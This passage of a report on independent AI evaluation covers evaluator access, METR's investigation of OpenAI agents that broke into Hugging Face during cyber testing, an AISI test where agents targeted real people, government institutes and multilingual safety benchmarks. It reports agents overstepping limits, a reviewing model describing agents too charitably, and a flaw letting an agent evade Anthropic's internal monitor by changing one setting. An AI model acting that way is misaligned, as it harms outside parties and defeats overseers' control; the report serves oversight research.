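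The reports did reasonably well at describing what the evaluators tested (1.25 points on average) and how (1.15). They did badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators got the job, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any information about access, computing power or time. Only 3 mentioned the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those 3 mostly described the people hired to provide a human baseline. No report stated when its results would expire, for example after a set amount of further training.

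Outside evaluators' reports scored no better on integrity than developers' reports. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 regulations, standards and company policies, and only two called for reports to disclose the evaluators' access and resources. Experts they interviewed said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work.

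Such omissions make a finding of no problems hard to interpret, because the evaluator might have had three days with a heavily restricted model or three months with every version. The sample ends in early 2025, however, and METR has since published a report that details its terms of access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI investigated and let outsiders investigate too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the outsiders found and how they worked.

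OpenAI admitted Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement on July 29 and planned for two days at OpenAI's offices. The visitors raised questions in their first draft about how OpenAI had put the data together, and noted in their second that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for two more days after each draft, for six days in total. METR published the report on August 26.

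OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR concluded that it had, since many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The agreement excluded several questions that the public might care about more, including whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether its planned fixes would work.

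METR took no fee, in keeping with its usual policy, but it accepted free credit to run OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The records of more than a thousand agents were often millions of words long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledges that the model might have given a misleading account. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, but did not catch it lying.

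The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that OpenAI supplied only part of what METR had said a thorough investigation would need.

| What METR considers necessary | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
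| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since training was out of scope |

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign that the assurance was false.

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. The report opens by stating that, except where indicated, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.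 This is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know whether the evaluator thinks the cuts matter.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident in the same week as METR's report. METR did not see that account in advance, and the agreement did not cover checking it. METR confirmed only its own answers to the seven questions, so the two reports do not confirm each other, though a reader might easily assume they do.

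### Present practice and full auditing

METR had to negotiate access from scratch in the weeks after the incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such one-off arrangements with something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with recognised standards.

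| | Usual practice | Full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model or product | The whole company, including its hardware, management and internal use of AI |
| Information | Mostly public, with some private access at the company's discretion | Model internals, training processes, management records and staff interviews |
| Terms | A separate contract each time, seldom public | Standard terms, with disclosure of financial ties |
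| Influence over scope and publication | Considerable for the company | Auditors set their own criteria, and the company may correct factual errors |
| Life of a finding | Seldom stated | Ends when the conditions behind it change |

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best that anyone achieves today, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Even the best current evaluations therefore depend to some extent on the company's honesty, as METR depended on OpenAI's word about the transcripts.

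The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social problems such as addiction to chatbots. The four specialist evaluators cover a narrower range. Discriminatory outputs might count as unintended behaviour, but environmental costs and the working conditions of annotators do not obviously fit anywhere. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the auditing, so they are in part recommending more work for their own employers. The proposal also includes an official body with the power to revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

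### Assessors inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues make a narrower proposal, called embedded assessment, that companies could adopt immediately. Independent evaluators would work inside the company, usually at its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

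Their best evidence is a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitor only checked activity that the company's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change one setting to get a different label and avoid the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator testing the model through an API could hardly have found it, since the flaw was not in the model.

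Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin by examining how an AI company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. The evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and the most serious might go to a government. METR's pilot at Anthropic apparently had no procedure for escalating unresolved problems. Anthropic fixed some of the serious problems quickly, but METR's report does not describe what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a problem.

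The main difficulty for a company is that on-site evaluators may learn trade secrets or find something embarrassing, which a court could force them to disclose. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but if companies could suppress bad reports, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is.

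The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of independent evaluation organisations, supports embedded assessments that meet minimum conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators must have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and have no significant commercial ties to the company. Their payment must not depend on their findings. METR's investigation at OpenAI met some of these conditions, since METR took no fee and disclosed its terms. Whether METR had full editorial control is less clear, because OpenAI could remove almost any non-public fact.

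The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. If they follow through, the few organisations that both work inside companies and test models before release may have to choose between the two. The initial subjects for embedded assessments all concern how companies use AI internally, so the assessments would teach the public much more about whether a company can control its own agents but very little about, for example, whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice in Bengali.

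### Legal requirements

Most access is voluntary, but the law has begun to require some outside scrutiny. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

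Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, goes further. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Every year they must also "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they have complied. Charnock and colleagues listed the measure among the regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation in September 2026.

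This audit checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as publishing what it was supposed to, and an auditor could do that without running a single test on a model. The word "retain" implies that the company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The auditor can only hold the company to the commitments it has made, and a promise to consult outsiders "as appropriate" is very hard to break. Still, a company could no longer shut out all outsiders in a given year, and evaluators would have regular work that did not depend on an invitation.

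### Dependence on access

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that independent evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that evaluators cannot be independent of companies that control whether and when they get access and what they may say afterwards. Some evaluators have also worked for the companies they test. An evaluator who criticises a company too harshly may not get access to the next model, so the public should not take an evaluator's silence as reassurance.

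The critics also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. They argue that because experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, a company should have to prove its model safe before going ahead. Under dangerous-capability evaluations, the company may instead proceed unless somebody finds a danger, and the people looking for it are often charities and public bodies with less money and access than the company has. The critics also say that evaluation attracts talent and funding that could go towards campaigning for strict laws.

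METR's report supports part of the first argument. METR acknowledges that its work depends on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that a painful experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their judgment calls when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its reasoning is understandable, since the public might otherwise have learned only what OpenAI chose to disclose. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been different without this concern.

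In a discussion of Shlegeris's essay, a reader compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron because Enron was too valuable a client. Shlegeris agreed that this tension was "pretty concerning" but said Redwood is mostly free of it, because losing its official relationships with AI companies would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. METR partly avoids the tension by refusing fees, but it could not do much of its work without the companies' cooperation.

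The burden of proof is better placed when evaluators review a company's own case for safety, because the company has to make the argument. Anthropic explains in its risk reports why it considers its risks acceptable, and METR looks for weaknesses in the argument. Outside reviewers have done the same for a document in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming. The company can still decide what to do if the reviewers are unconvinced.

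An evaluator could also assume the worst whenever a company withholds information. According to Shlegeris, the ratings project AI Lab Watch did something like this when it gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind employees, who had inside knowledge, thought the score was wrong and took the ratings less seriously. Assuming the worst avoids rewarding secrecy, as giving companies the benefit of the doubt would, but the evaluator may lose credibility with the people best placed to fix the problem.

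Companies have acted on some outside evaluations, so the critics' argument that these evaluations change nothing is weaker than their others. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests, and Anthropic closed holes that METR had found. A law that requires evaluations will also work better if experienced evaluators already exist. But OpenAI and Anthropic were free to ignore the findings, and neither evaluator could have stopped a release.

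One commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and thought the law might have to require this for serious incidents. A legal right of access would largely free evaluators from needing to stay on good terms with the companies. It would not shift the burden of proof to the companies unless the law also required them to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

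## Government testing institutes

Nearly all government institutes test a model only when the developer agrees, although a government could give its testers the legal right of access that METR lacks. The institutes' advantages over private evaluators are secret information, formal agreements with companies and other governments, and a more direct way to turn test results into official action.

### What a government adds

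Some tests need information that only a state holds. Intelligence officers who have watched real attackers target power grids may be best placed to judge whether a model's plan for attacking one would work. They can't tell a private evaluator what they know unless its staff have security clearance. In October 2024, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators have a unique ability to bring such information into their tests. The UK government says AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and Britain's defence science agencies.

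Governments can also sign agreements that give their testers steadier access than a single invitation. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access. Later that year they published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Australian institute.

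A government can also act on what it learns. In October 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a requirement that no independent evaluator could impose.

Most institutes cannot require developers to give them access to a model. Leading developers voluntarily let AISI test models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The US centre has also relied on voluntary agreements since its creation. The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these powers.

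### The institutes compared

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about six months after its founding. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, less per year than the US centre receives.

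The best evidence of what the institutes do comes from their joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) read the published reports of all three joint tests (November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025) and recorded each institute's role. The table combines their findings with other published work.

| Institute | Main kind of work | Tests on the public record |
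|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | Tests models | Ran models in all three exercises; many tests of its own, including GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) |
| US (CAISSI) | Tests models, drafts guidance on testing | Ran models in November 2024; assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI (July 2026) |
| Singapore | Tests models | Ran models in all three exercises |
| Japan | Some testing, much translation and annotation | Ran its own tests in Japanese (February 2025) |
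| South Korea | Some testing, much translation and annotation | Ran variations on tests of AI agents (July 2025) |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Ran cybersecurity tests of agents (July 2025) |
| Canada | Translation, annotation and analysis | No recorded model runs in any exercise |
| India | Coordinates research by universities and other partners (announced January 2025) | No part in the joint exercises |
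| China (AI Safety and Development Association) | Coordinates existing research bodies (launched February 2025) | No part in the joint exercises; members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory test models themselves |

The British, American and Singaporean institutes have led model testing across all or much of an exercise. The only other institute to do so is Japan's, which shared the lead in the February 2025 exercise. The Indian and Chinese bodies mainly coordinate work done by others. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these bodies but one of the smallest recorded roles in the joint tests, where it designed nothing. Adan and colleagues caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants', so a role missing from the reports may simply not have been recorded.

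The publications of AISI, the largest institute, from February 2024 to October 2026 give a good idea of its priorities. Many are tests for cyberattacks, biological misuse and sabotage by models. Others cover persuasion, election information and fraud, and a June 2026 benchmark tests, in five languages, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. None of the titles or summaries concerns discrimination or the environmental effects of AI. The focus on security fits the institute's mandate and makes sense because its main advantage is secret knowledge. But it means that a sevenfold or eightfold difference in budget between institutes is a poor guide to how much work they do on social impacts.

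Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The British and American institutes can therefore examine a Chinese company's open model more freely than an American company's closed one. AISI found that two of the Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

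### The US centre

The US centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

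In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, and the centre has lost other staff.

The centre also stopped publishing its research. It and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

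Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

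In a November Associated Press article, two former government officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, but it is much harder to tell now that the centre has stopped publishing its reports. Outside experts can no longer compare them with AISI's results or repeat some of the tests, and the public has no way of knowing whether a reassuring government statement reflects what the testers found.

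On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would make the centre permanent by writing it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

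Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and, in a separate amendment, lifting a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum and promised to work on it. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Even then, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money each year through a separate law.

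### A chemistry test from a data company

The centre's small budget helps explain why it has turned to a company for tests. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, released a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. It was the first product of a research agreement that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities to joint research but cannot pay its partner.

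DualChem contains 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make something useful or something dangerous, whereas most earlier benchmarks in the field used openly harmful requests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The test measures how much a model would help a novice and whether it recognises the danger.

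Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. On average, they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

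Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. He said Scale contributed its ability to build tests, and the centre contributed knowledge of the risks. Fenkell thinks the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields.

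Relying on Scale is a reasonable way for a small institute to get a large test quickly. Scale has also kept the questions private, so developers can't train their models on them. But the centre depends on a company with its own interests in the AI industry. Scale's customers include the developers whose models it evaluates, and Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. These ties are not evidence that DualChem favours anyone's models, but they do mean that the government needs enough chemists and test designers of its own to notice if a future test did.

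The centre no longer publishes its own findings, so the public learned about DualChem from Scale. Congress had begun asking two months earlier why the centre had stopped publishing.

### The September 2026 access dispute

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

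A senior US official told Politico that the administration had made the request "because they're American companies", and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the government's partners received the models. There is some logic to this, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws might find them in American government systems, and testing it first would give officials time to fix them.

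The dispute came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to selected American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

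In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

AISI had few ways to respond. Its access depended on the companies' goodwill, and the companies had more to fear from the US government than from the British one. The delay could also have been long if the US review fell to CAISI, which had an eighth of AISI's budget and no permanent director. Even a few weeks matter for pre-deployment testing, because a finding that arrives after release cannot affect the first version that customers use.

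On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had lifted the restriction and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeats this without independent confirmation, since neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately replied to Reuters. AISI's later results support the Telegraph's account, because AISI could hardly have run GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, on Zero Energy unless OpenAI had helped.

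The reversal did not change AISI's legal position. The same administration or a future one could repeat the request, and a developer could comply without breaking British law.

AISI had already lost some of its testing capacity that summer. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of its cyber tests targeted real people and organisations on the internet in late July. AISI then stopped all related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. By October 1 it had tightened the security of its evaluations, but some of that work remained unfinished.

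### The international network

Ten governments and institutions founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's changing priorities and announces that the UK will coordinate the network.

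The network has no power over its members or over AI companies. Members use it to compare methods and to pursue national interests. NIST (2026) said the US centre would use its discussions to promote good measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests". The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) links to further advice from individual members. Canada's institute argues for being open about methods but keeping dangerous test questions secret, and France's recommends that evaluators with little time start with quick, cheap tests.

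#### Tests in several languages

The members have published three joint tests, all involving more than one language. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute gave the model a general knowledge test in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second tested safety directly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute led a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili, Malay and Telugu. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. They translated these into the other nine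 languages, producing over 6,000 more.

Singapore ran the prompts in every language. A third language model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People from the participating institutes then checked the judgments in their own languages, and their answers counted where they differed from the model's.

The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. Protection against tricks was weakest and protection of intellectual property was strongest. In Kiswahili the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points, so the choice of model could matter more than the language. In five languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

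The human checks were essential because the judging model disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Those error rates are as large as the gap between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. A developer that tested its safeguards in Telugu using only an automated judge could easily miss a real difference or find a false one.

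Vij and colleagues also acknowledge that the reported results come from one run per language, that most languages had few human reviewers, and that some translated prompts kept English names that would sound odd to a local speaker. The source of the prompts is another limitation, because all but 48 of the 699 came from benchmarks by Meta and MLCommons, an industry consortium. Translating them can show whether a safeguard against a known harm works in Kiswahili, but it can't reveal a type of fraud common in Nairobi that the benchmark developers didn't know about.

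#### Writing tasks and running them

The third exercise, in July 2025, partly fixed this. It tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Singapore led the fraud and leakage tests, which were run in nine languages, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader, but Adan and colleagues list it only as a contributor. The United States did not take part. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks its own staff had chosen to an international test.

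However, Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automated judges again had trouble, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judging model. For most kinds of risk they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part to check the Telugu and Hindi results.

Adan and colleagues think the division of work is itself a problem. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools, while Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises. An institute that only writes tasks can't repeat the test when a new model comes out. They recommend that every participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of a test, including deciding how to score it.

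Canada is rich and had much the same role as Kenya in the second exercise, so poverty alone cannot explain the pattern. Either institute may have preferred to specialise. Having one institute run everything also makes it easier to compare languages, because the software and settings stay the same. But independent runs can show whether the computing set-up affected the results, and Australia and Japan repeated parts of the second exercise on their own systems to check this.

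Kenya would not need frontier-scale computing to do the same, at least with open-weight models like those in the second exercise. It would still need money for hardware or cloud services, staff to run the tests and a scoring method that works in Kiswahili.

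## Universities and regional research communities

Universities and regional research groups already write tests like the ones Kenya's institute contributed. They know things that evaluators in London or San Francisco usually don't, such as which scams and rumours are going around, which words are insults and what the local law forbids. For example, a stock tip can be ordinary conversation in one country and unlicensed solicitation in another.

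Work by universities and regional research communities matters because safeguards are often weaker outside English, as the government institutes' joint tests found. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found that safety training in English alone was not enough to protect models across twelve European languages. They work at NASK, a Polish national research institute, and University College London, and they experimented on open-weight Llama models. A university in Lagos or Jakarta, however, normally first gets access to the most capable closed models on the day customers do.

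A shortage of computing power is less of an obstacle to writing a test than to running it many times or training a model on the results. Adan and colleagues mention that AI developers offer free credits for safety research, and that Google and Microsoft run academic cloud programmes available in Africa. These help, but some of the donors build the models that need testing, and a group that depends on donations can't plan far ahead. Steady funding matters most after publication, when somebody has to finish uploading the data, correct the translations and repeat the test on new models.

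### The dominance of English

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues measured how much safety research deals with languages other than English. They looked at papers from 2020 to 2024 in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they believe cover more languages than general machine-learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for "safe" and "safety", read the nearly 300 matching papers, and recorded each one's topic and languages. They discarded 28% as unrelated to language-model safety. The table shows the rest, with the last column calculated from their counts.

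| Year | English only | Another language or several | Share not limited to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues describe a growing language gap, which widened in absolute numbers from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that went beyond English hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and it was higher in both years than in 2020. Research on other languages is growing about as fast as research on English, from a much lower base.

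The count also overstates the attention other languages receive, because most of them are studied only as part of large groups. Chinese comes second to English with about a tenth as many papers, and many of those cover several languages at once. Afrikaans appears in a single paper, along with about 30 other languages. A study that broad can show that a model does worse in Afrikaans, but it has little room to explain why. Every paper on a language other than English states which language it studied, while 50.6% of the English-only papers do not.

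As of 2025, developers were not filling the gap. Yong and colleagues checked 24 top-ranked models that had system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red teaming in more than one language.

When developers do test several languages, they often report only an average, which can hide a poor score in one of them. Yong and colleagues looked for this by recalculating an older comparison of models in ten languages. ChatGPT had a better average score for harmlessness than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 against 82.2, but it scored 62.6 in its worst language, while PaLM-2 never fell below 70.1. Both models are long obsolete, but averages can still hide such gaps in newer models.

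The survey probably misses some regional work because it leaves out papers whose abstracts use neither "safe" nor "safety". This could exclude a paper on hate speech in Nigeria, and African researchers have produced more data on hate speech than on any other subject.

### A claim about ten languages

In August 2026, Black in AI Safety & Ethics (BASE) published an audit of this African data, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 21 resources that include Hausa, Swahili or French. They treated each language within a resource as a separate "slice", for a total of 25, and recorded 31 facts about each slice, such as who wrote the items and whether a native speaker had reviewed them. They then compared the claims in each resource's paper with its methods section, its tables and, where possible, the downloadable files.

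*UbuntuGuard* (2026) is a benchmark in ten African languages. Each item pairs a conversation between a user and an AI assistant with a written policy, and the model under test has to decide whether the assistant's replies comply. *UbuntuGuard* started with questions that experts had written in English, used language models to turn them into policies and conversations, and translated the results by machine. In each language, one native speaker checked twenty samples. *UbuntuGuard* also scored the translations automatically, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

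The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Swahili conversations 96.99. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31. The creators also released the Hausa policies, despite their score of only 66.37.

UbuntuGuard's Hausa policies fell less than four points short of the threshold for translation quality. This is a serious weakness because the policy contains the rule the model is supposed to apply, so a model with perfect Hausa could give the wrong verdict if the translation had garbled that rule. The shortfall is small and an automatic score is only a rough guide to quality, but the Hausa policies also scored 27 points below the Swahili ones, which went through the same process, and that gap is stronger evidence of a problem. A developer could cite UbuntuGuard as evidence of testing in all ten African languages it covers, and a reader would naturally assume that the Hausa test was about as good as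 the Swahili one.

Onuoha and colleagues found other problems with claims of coverage. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests whether users can trick models past their safeguards in seven African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were available for download. The NaijaOffens dataset page lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items combines three older collections, parts of which also appear in another dataset, so a model that passed tests on both would wrongly appear to have passed two independent tests.

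The range of harms covered also varies by language. Onuoha and colleagues looked for items originally written in each language, not translated into it, in six categories of harm. French and Swahili each had such items in four categories. Hausa had them in two, hate speech and harassment. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any on self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss these subjects through euphemism, so a translated prompt is especially likely to differ from what a real user would write.

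The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain this pattern. Swahili has original data on political misinformation because local researchers had a reason to study the problem and collected tweets about an election. French has far more resources but no such data in the audit.

The audit by Onuoha and colleagues has weaknesses that they criticise in others' work. Only one person assessed each slice, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. They found their sources by following citations and expect they missed some. They also say they dropped NaijaOffens, although it still appears among the 25 slices. None of this affects the UbuntuGuard scores, which UbuntuGuard's creators published themselves.

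*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 50 studies, shows that the problem extends well beyond these three languages. The review concludes that developers of safety tests still rely mainly on translation, which can change a prompt's meaning and miss harms rooted in a particular culture. It also describes a vicious circle in which models see little text in a language during training, so later safety training has less to build on, and poor benchmarks make the resulting failures hard to find.

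One study in the review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into English and then checking it for toxic language worked better than checking the original with a multilingual tool. This method misses insults that lose their offensive meaning in translation.

### A safety test from Taiwan

The Taiwan Safety Benchmark is a good example of what local authors can add. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built it at MediaTek Research, the research arm of a Taiwanese chip company, and describe it in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*. Two of the five authors were interns from National Taiwan University. The benchmark tests safety filters, the programs that screen what users send to a chatbot, rather than the chatbots themselves.

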